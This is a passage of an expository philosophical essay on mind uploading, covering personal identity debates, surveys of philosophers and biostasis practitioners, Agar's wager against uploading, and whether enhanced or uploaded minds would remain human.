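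Corabi and Schneider think the same problems arise for gradual replacement. For example, if the robots also sent each neuron's data to a second machine, the procedure would again end with two uploads. A defender of Chalmers could answer that only one of them would have developed from Dave's working brain while he was awake. This answer distinguishes the two uploads, but it makes survival depend on the history of the process as well as on the pattern it preserves.

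Pigliucci illustrates his own doubt with the transporter in *Star Trek*, which takes Captain Kirk apart and rebuilds him elsewhere. He thinks it kills Kirk every time and that the man who steps out is a copy. On this view, destructive scanning would also kill the person and produce a copy. The example is persuasive to people who already think that survival requires the same body, but others could accept that the man who steps out is still Kirk.

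Gubrud accuses believers in uploading of bringing back the soul under other names. Moravec says that a person's "pattern" moves to the machine, and Kurzweil uses the same word. Gubrud replies that nothing moves, because uploading means measuring one physical object and building another. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, similarly argues that uploading could work only if a mind were an abstract object, like a novel, and not a particular thing, like one printed copy of it. A person could then have many instances, as a novel has many copies. The leading theories of personal identity assume that each mind is a particular thing, so he thinks they all rule out uploading.

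These objections succeed against the idea that a mind is transferred from one container to another, but psychological theorists don't have to believe that anything is transferred. A university can move to new buildings and replace all its staff and still be the same university, without a soul passing from the old one to the new, as long as the later institution grows out of the earlier one in the right way. The dispute is then about whether an emulation built from a brain scan grows out of the original person in the right way, and intuitions differ.

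### Whether survival is what matters

Parfit thought that what matters is your mental links to a future person, and that people are wrong to worry about whether that person would be you. He imagined that surgeons could divide your brain and put each half into a different body, and that both patients woke with your memories and character. Both would have these links with you, but you can't be identical to both. Yet it would be odd to regard the operation as being as bad as death, since either half alone would have counted as survival and the only difference is that both succeeded.

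In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit imagined a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In one version, the scanner leaves him alive but damages his heart, so that he has only a few days left. He argued that dying while his replica lives on would be about as good as ordinary survival. If so, someone facing a destructive scan only needs to know how fully their memories, intentions and character will continue, not whether the upload will strictly be them.

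According to Chalmers, the optimist's best reply to the argument about BioDave and DigiDave is that Dave can survive as both, in the sense that matters, without being identical to either. But if both are equally Dave's continuation, it is unclear why BioDave should keep the house, the savings and the marriage.

Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, proposes a compromise based on the distinction between types and tokens. Two copies of a novel are two tokens of one type. He holds that uploading loses the token, this particular person, but saves the type, and that people may have good reason to think this worth the loss. A person who wants their projects completed and their children cared for might agree, but someone who mainly wants to go on having experiences would probably find it no more comforting than knowing that a twin would survive them.

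Parfit's conclusion would also apply to people whose brains were never scanned. Chalmers imagines a superintelligent AI that rebuilds someone from brain images, videos, letters and friends' memories. If it made a perfect functional match for Einstein, an optimist could say that Einstein had woken from a long coma. But the records would have large gaps that the AI would have to fill with guesses, so the result would be continuous with Einstein only where the records had preserved something of him.

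### What philosophers and practitioners believe

The 2020 PhilPapers survey, the best-known survey of philosophers, included the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" About 54 per cent of those who answered accepted or leaned towards death, and about 28 per cent survival. In total, 1,785 philosophers took part in the survey, though not all answered this question.

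In the same survey, 40.1 per cent of respondents said that a person who uses a teletransporter, which builds a new body out of new matter, dies, and 35.2 per cent said the person survives (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025, *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*). Doubts about machine consciousness can't explain those answers, because the new body still has a biological brain, but they may partly explain why respondents were more pessimistic about uploading.

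Chalmers gives figures from an earlier PhilPapers survey of 931 professional philosophers, conducted in 2009, that let readers compare the respondents' theories with their verdicts on the teletransporter.

| View of personal identity | Share who accepted or leaned towards it | Of these, teletransporter is survival | Of these, teletransporter is death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological | 34% | 67% | 22% |
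| Biological | 17% | 12% | 70% |
| Further-fact | 12% | 33% | 47% |
| All respondents | – | 38% | 31% |

People's opinions about the machine closely match their theories of identity, but more than a fifth of those with a psychological view still called it death. They may think continuity has to come about in the normal way, through a brain that keeps working.

People who work on preserving the dead are much more hopeful. McKenzie and colleagues surveyed practitioners of biostasis, the long-term preservation of people in the hope of reviving them. They invited 46 people and 22 replied. They asked respondents about whole brain emulation, done optimally, "as a revival option for yourself". Thirteen mostly or fully expected that it would be revival and allow continuity of experience, and three leaned that way (73 per cent in total). Five (23 per cent) leaned towards or expected the opposite,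 and one was unsure. The sample is small, so each person accounts for almost 5 percentage points, and people who think revival is possible are more likely to enter the field. The paper also mentions a survey of cryonicists, people who want to be frozen after death, in which only about half felt that an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

On consciousness alone, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts, including AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters, in February and March 2025 for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds, defined as computer systems with a capacity for subjective experience, are possible in principle. The median was 88 per cent for brain simulations and 70 per cent for machine learning systems, which include today's chatbots. The median estimate of the chance that somebody would have created a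 digital mind was 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

Respondents thought the first digital mind would most likely be a machine learning system, so those dates are not forecasts for uploading. Caviola and Saad recruited partly through groups that study digital minds, and they warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find such minds plausible or important. Still, their respondents were far more confident that a brain simulation could be conscious than philosophers in general are that a person could survive being uploaded.

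### A bet on uploading

Agar argues that a sensible person would refuse to upload even if they thought it would probably work. He models the choice on Pascal's wager about the existence of God. If Kurzweil is right, an upload is conscious and is you, and you gain abilities that no biological brain could have. If Searle is right, uploading kills you and replaces you with a machine that has no mind. Someone who refuses lives on in either case, with whatever improvements a biological brain allows. Agar thinks that a 20 per cent chance that Searle is right, or even less, makes uploading irrational.

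The arithmetic shows what this requires. Let *p* be the chance that uploading succeeds, *U* the value of the life that follows and *V* the value of the life you would have if you refused. If death counts as zero, uploading is the better bet when

p × U > V, or U/V > 1/p.

| Chance that the upload would be conscious and you | Uploading is the better bet if success is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.05 times the life you would otherwise have |
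| 80% | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 28% | 3.6 times |

At 80 per cent, then, Agar has to show that a successful upload's life would be less than 1.25 times as good as the alternative. He gives three reasons. He expects medicine to reach longevity escape velocity before anyone can upload, so people who refused would still have very long, healthy lives. Extra powers also bring diminishing returns. Most people would prefer a one-in-ten chance of a million dollars to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a hundred million, although the average winnings are equal, because the first million satisfies most of their wishes. And a vastly more intelligent mind might stop caring about its children or its ideals, an outcome the person would now consider bad even if the upload succeeded.

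Agar's calculation understates the risk in one respect, because it covers only whether uploads are conscious. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they are, and a 60 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be you, the overall chance of success is 48 per cent.

In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that a rule against anything that might cause death can't guide action, because too many ordinary activities carry some risk. His objection works against a rule that forbids every risk, but Agar accepts that the probabilities matter, and people wouldn't cross a road if doing so carried a 20 per cent risk of death.

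Agar's argument is weaker on the value of refusing to upload. He makes an exception for the terminally ill, who have little to lose, but this may cover far more people than he suggests. If escape velocity does not arrive first, almost everyone will eventually be in that position, and a healthy person can wait until then to decide. Current plans for emulation begin with a brain preserved after death, when refusing would no longer save a life. Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation argues the opposite of Agar in his essay *Killed by bad philosophy*. He imagines people in 2110 concluding that their grandparents died needlessly because they couldn't accept that they were physical machines.

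Some outcomes of uploading may be worse than death, which both sides of this bet assume is the worst. A conscious upload could have a badly made body, or be controlled by an operator who cuts off its senses. McKenzie and colleagues mention the danger of running on a system controlled by someone who doesn't care about your interests, and note that this may worry people more if they believe the upload would be them. For these people, a higher chance of surviving as the upload also means a higher chance of suffering such harms.

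## Whether an adapted mind would still be human

An upload could be conscious and the same person as before without being human. A fairy-tale prince who spends a year as a frog is still the prince, though he isn't human that year. The adaptation objection ends with a similar possibility, that a mind that doesn't break down under new input may turn into something else. How likely that is depends partly on what "human" means.

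### Three senses of "human"

Biologically, a human is a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. Psychologically, a human is a mind with human emotions, needs and limits. Socially, a human is someone who takes part in human life, with its families, friendships, rivalries and obligations. Someone may be human in one sense and not in another. The philosopher Eric Olson writes in *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* that an uploaded person "may be psychologically human, but not biologically".

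| | Biological sense | Psychological sense | Social sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological person aged 500 | Yes | Yes, though without the frailty of old age | Yes, if people of other ages still share a life with them |
| Upload with a faithful simulated body | No | Yes, if the copy is accurate | Yes, if it has company at its own speed |
| Upload that has rewritten itself | No | Less so with each human trait it removes | Perhaps only among minds like its own |

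The biological sense of "human" gives the clearest answer for uploads, which is that they would not be human. It is also the least useful answer, because a faithful upload would think and feel as it did before. The social sense depends on other people as well as on the mind itself. An upload that ran 1,000 times faster than its children could hardly talk with them over dinner, even if its feelings were still human.

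### Copying human limits or dropping them

The historian Michael Bess, in *The Implausibility of Transmigrating Human Consciousness into a Machine Body*, uses the psychological and social senses together. He argues that human consciousness depends on a human body and on a life among other people, which creates a dilemma for anyone who wants to move into a machine:

1. The machine either reproduces most of the main abilities and limits of a human body, in a human social setting, or it doesn't.
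2. If it does, the result is one more humanlike person, who gains little except a tougher body and the chance to have copies.
3. If it doesn't, the result may be conscious and have remarkable new abilities, but it isn't human.
4. So uploading either changes little or costs people their humanity.

The limits he means include pain, hunger, disease, irrationality, inattention and lapses of memory. He adds to the third step that the original person would no longer be there to enjoy the new abilities. That is a separate claim about personal identity and needs its own argument, because a mind might stop feeling hunger and still remember its childhood.

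The dilemma is weaker than it looks because its first step leaves out intermediate cases. Some people are born unable to feel pain and others go decades without serious illness, and nobody doubts that they are human. An upload could presumably be free of disease but keep the other human limits. Bess requires only most of the main features, so he might allow this, but he doesn't say which limits a mind could lose and still be human.

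The second step also understates the value of durability. Bess imagines someone who sees a bus coming and sends their mind over the internet to a spare body at home. He accepts that this would be an advantage, though far less than is hoped for by transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. But many people would settle for it. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) cites an analysis of how much extra pay Americans demand for dangerous work, which values a worker's life at about $7 million. At that rate, a worker wants about $700 more a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 annual risk of death.

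People's stated wishes are less consistent. In a survey that Bostrom describes, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, yet 64 per cent said reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and avoiding smoking, alcohol and stress. Many of those who gave lower ages may have been picturing extra years of bad health. A healthy upload with back-up copies would avoid that, so someone who wants more of an ordinary life could happily accept the second step of the dilemma.

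The third step is more troubling for the adaptation objection. Engineers can help an upload cope with unfamiliar input by changing the input, for example by simulating a body and a town. They can also change the mind, for example by raising its plasticity or rebuilding it to follow several trains of thought at once. SelfAwarePatterns' *Michael Graziano on mind uploading* suggests that an uploaded mind could be altered to need no body, but that such alterations "would move it ever further away from humanity". If so, an upload that copes by being altered avoids a breakdown but becomes less human. Changing the input avoids both outcomes, provided the upload can go on living that way.

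### The price of a simulated body

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, gives an economic reason why an adapted mind might not still be human. He pictures a distant future in which uploads and AI programs share a vast computer network and trade their work for memory and computing time. The uploads need simulated bodies and physical-looking surroundings to stay sane, so data might appear to them as books and money as gold, while the AI programs handle the data directly. He compares an upload among them to someone in a deep-sea diving suit among acrobatic dolphins.

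He estimates that a human mind would take up less than 10^15 bits, and supposes that a body and its surroundings would need a thousand times as much. Over 99.9 per cent of what an upload pays for storage would then go on things other than its mind. He expects many uploads to economise, first by dropping the simulated body and the parts of the brain that interpret the senses, and keeping only the details they notice. Then they would replace some of their mental processes with better ones bought from the AI programs. A mind that did all this would think with no trace of a body, and he says it "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

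The estimate probably exaggerates the pressure, because neighbours can share their surroundings. A town of 10,000 uploads needs only one set of streets. The argument also depends on uploads having to compete with AI programs for a living. An upload with savings, or a legal right to enough computing time, could keep its body simply because it wanted to.

### Traits that need constraints

Kaj Sotala, in *Technology will destroy human nature*, argues more generally that human traits last only while something maintains them. Fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes over thousands of years, because eyes use energy and no longer help. The essay's main example is a 1967 experiment in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman put RNA from a virus into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, then repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The RNA no longer had to make a protein coat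 or do anything else except reproduce, so the strands that copied themselves fastest took over. After 74 generations they had shrunk from 4,500 chemical units to 220.

Today nobody can merge with another mind, rewrite their own desires or make a thousand copies of themselves. Sotala thinks these limits keep humans within a small subset of possible minds, and that if technology removed the limits, competition would favour minds outside that subset. If employers could copy their best workers, for instance, minds that cared only about work might come to outnumber those that also cared about music and friends.

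Competition of this kind changes how common different kinds of minds are without changing any individual mind. An upload that kept its love of music would still be human in the psychological sense, even if few others were like it, as long as it could pay to keep running. But the change could come quickly, because uploads might copy themselves in hours, while 74 human generations take about 2,000 years. Selection in Spiegelman's dish favored only fast copying, but a society could reward other things or restrict copying. Bostrom has suggested a single world authority strong enough to control such competition, but Sotala expects every attempt to fail.

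Temptation could change an individual mind even without competition. Someone having a bad day might edit their brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem a little less repellent, making the next edit easier. This is a more serious threat to an upload that wants to stay human, because each change also affects its judgement of the next.

### Emulated people who stay human

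In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects competition among uploads to be at least as fierce, but he thinks they would stay recognisably human because engineers would copy brains without understanding them. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer, which programmers can do without knowing how the program works. The engineers could make a limited set of small adjustments but couldn't usefully reorganise the mind.

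Uploads would therefore be unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely, though they might become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. The most deeply rooted traits, such as those people share with most mammals, would last longest. Reason's review of the book, *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, lists love, friendship, sex, rituals and conflict among the things that would survive.

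A critique on the economics site Econlib (2016) objects that employers would choose robot-like people to emulate, so the results would differ only modestly from other AI. Some of Hanson's own predictions support this objection. Most wages would go to copies of only 1,000 people, who might work 12 hours of each subjective day, and most copies would exist only for one short task. But he also expects that those 1,000 people would be unusually likely to be married, religious and agreeable, because such people tend to be more productive. They would still be human, though of a rare kind, as Olympic champions are.

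A bigger weakness is Hanson's assumption that when uploads arrive, other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human abilities. AI already proves new theorems, while nobody has emulated even a worm, so highly capable AI will almost certainly come first. That AI might understand brains well enough to redesign them, and engineers' ignorance would then no longer protect uploads from being changed. Hanson's prediction is therefore more convincing for the first uploads than for those a century later.

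### The case against radical enhancement

Agar, the philosopher who advises against betting on uploading, also disagrees with some people who would keep their biological brains. In *Humanity's End*, he argues against Kurzweil, de Grey and Bostrom, among others. His later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*, separates moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can now reach, from radical enhancement, which goes far beyond them. His examples of radical enhancement include a 15-minute marathon and a 1,000-year life, according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He accepts some moderate enhancement but thinks too much enhancement undermines human identity.

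On this view, even the 500-year-old has gone too far. Agar worries, among other things, that people with centuries ahead of them would give up fast cars and distant travel as too dangerous. His worry is partly supported by the fact that a one-in-a-million risk of death on a trip shortens life by an average of 21 minutes for someone with 40 years left, but by almost nine hours for someone with 1,000 years left. The reviewer replies that young people already have the most years to lose and still do many dangerous things. This is good evidence that people don't weigh risks by counting the years they could lose.

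Agar's argument about changed values is harder to answer. In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, aliens take over sleeping people, who keep their memories but lose the capacity for love, ambition and faith. The altered people are content and urge others to join them, but their contentment is plainly a poor reason to do so. Agar concludes that people should judge a radical change by the values they have now, not those they would have afterwards.

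The reviewer points out that many people have seen social change this way, including Romans who feared Christianity and white Southerners who opposed racial integration. New values aren't always worse, so we can conclude very little from a change in someone's values. The film is frightening because the audience can see that the altered people no longer love anyone. An outsider could check an upload for that kind of loss without first deciding whose values were right.

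Agar also argues that people enjoy others' achievements partly because they can imagine what it would be like to perform them. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, applies this to science. If radically enhanced scientists discovered how humanity came to be, ordinary scientists might have to accept the answer without understanding it. The two groups would then have less and less to say to each other, which would make the enhanced less human in the social sense even if they kept every human emotion.

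### Growing up

Bostrom replies with the example of growing up, which also counts against Williams's worry about a changed character. If the standard for remaining oneself is loose, an adult is still the person the baby was, and someone who acquired superhuman abilities could remain themselves too. Both might fail a strict standard, but nobody thinks growing up is a misfortune for the child.

A child is human before and after growing up, so the comparison can't show that a greatly altered mind would still be human. It can show only that a very large change can be good for the person who goes through it, and Bostrom claims no more than that. He calls a being "posthuman" if its health, intellect or emotional capacity greatly exceeds what any human can now reach without new technology. By this definition, a healthy 500-year-old would be posthuman and still belong to the human species.

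Bostrom illustrates the idea with someone celebrating a 170th birthday, who has invented new art forms and feels stronger than ever. They talk with friends in a language descended from English, about thoughts that ordinary people could not have. The life sounds enjoyable, but the language would shut out anyone without the same enhancements. He assumes a whole society of posthumans, so the person would have company, though perhaps not the people they grew up with.

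One could object that what is good for a living thing depends on its kind. It wouldn't be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron, even a thriving one. Bostrom replies that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, and no single function to fulfil. A farmer has reason to look after the crops, but this doesn't give him reason to remain a farmer for life. Bostrom accepts that some people have commitments that would make changing in kind bad for them. His example is a Mr Bloggs, who values his devotion to his wife above everything else, and whose wife very much wants him to stay as he is.

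### Small steps

If change came slowly enough, no single step would seem to make anyone stop being human. Brennan bases a programme on this idea, in which each generation improves only moderately on the last. Suppose that people at first live to 80 and that each generation lives a fifth longer than its parents. After ten generations, people would live to almost 500, though no generation would have found its own improvement extraordinary.

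Even if each generation differs only slightly from the one before, the last may not be as human as the first, just as Parfit's patient may not survive being turned into Greta Garbo a few cells at a time. Evolution provides a real example. Brennan treats *Homo erectus* as the ancestor of *Homo sapiens*, and although no mother in that line belonged to a different species from her child, small steps still led from one species to the other. Brennan accepts that people at the end of the programme might feel as distant from us as we do from *Homo erectus*, and calls this a sacrifice that humanity could choose to make to improve itself.

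Brennan's programme also protects individuals by ruling out enhancements that take anyone more than moderately beyond their own starting point, which researchers would measure from the age of two. Larger changes would have to come before birth or in the first years of life, when a person has few memories and values to lose. An upload that altered itself every year for a century would break this rule, even if each alteration was small.

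Brennan makes one exception, for people who refused enhancement and later want to catch up. They could choose a radical change after a full assessment, but Brennan compares the choice to voluntary euthanasia because the old self might not survive. A bystander in a technological singularity who wanted to keep up might face the same choice.

Bostrom has a different test, which allows for great change within one life. He thinks someone is most likely to remain the same person if the change is gradual and freely chosen, adds abilities without removing old ones, and preserves memories, relationships and many basic desires. The condition about desires matters most for an upload that edits itself, because free choice is a weak safeguard once earlier edits have changed what it wants.

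An upload could guard against this by waking a saved copy of its earlier self before each major change and asking for the copy's opinion. The copy would notice losses that the altered mind no longer cared about. But it might be too cautious, just as a five-year-old would probably reject most of adult life if asked.

### Whether staying human matters

People who agree on whether an altered mind would still be human often disagree on whether ceasing to be human would be a loss.

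| Author | Would the mind still be human? | Would it matter if not? |
|---|---|---|
| Bess | Not without most human limits and a human social life | Yes, because the original self would be gone |
| Moravec | Not once it had shed every trace of a body | He regrets little and calls the resulting clarity of thought wonderful |
| Sotala | Probably not, once the constraints had gone | Yes, because most people value at least some of the traits at risk |
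| Agar | Radical enhancement undermines human identity | Yes, enough to stop at moderate enhancement |
| Hanson | Yes, recognisably so | He asks readers to see uploads' lives from the uploads' point of view before rejecting them |
| Bostrom | It would be posthuman, though it could keep much of its old character | Not in itself, since the new life could be very good |
| Brennan | Perhaps not, after many generations | It would be a loss, but an acceptable one if people were better off |

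*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a spectrum from transhumanists, who would generally let people choose their own enhancements, to bioconservatives, who oppose such changes. *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) places Agar between the two. More knowledge of the brain would not resolve this dispute. Bess and Moravec both believe a mind without human limits would not be human, but only Bess thinks this counts against such a mind.

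The biological sense of "human" seems to matter least. If a faithful upload still loved its children and laughed at the same jokes, it would be hard to say what it had lost by no longer being biologically human. The psychological and social senses matter more because they include things people value for their own sake, such as affection and shared understanding. But they also include envy, cruelty and forgetfulness, and a mind that lost only those would be less typically human without obviously being worse off. An upload deciding whether to alter itself would do better to ask which traits it would lose than whether it would still count as human.

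Other people may have reason to care even if the altered mind doesn't. Agar fears that radically enhanced beings might have a higher moral status than humans. If a rescuer can save only a cat or a person from a fire, most people think it should be the person. By the same reasoning, a rescuer might one day be obliged to save an enhanced being and leave a human. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that beings with better moral judgement might instead decide that people have undervalued animals, and treat everyone below them more kindly than people treat animals now.
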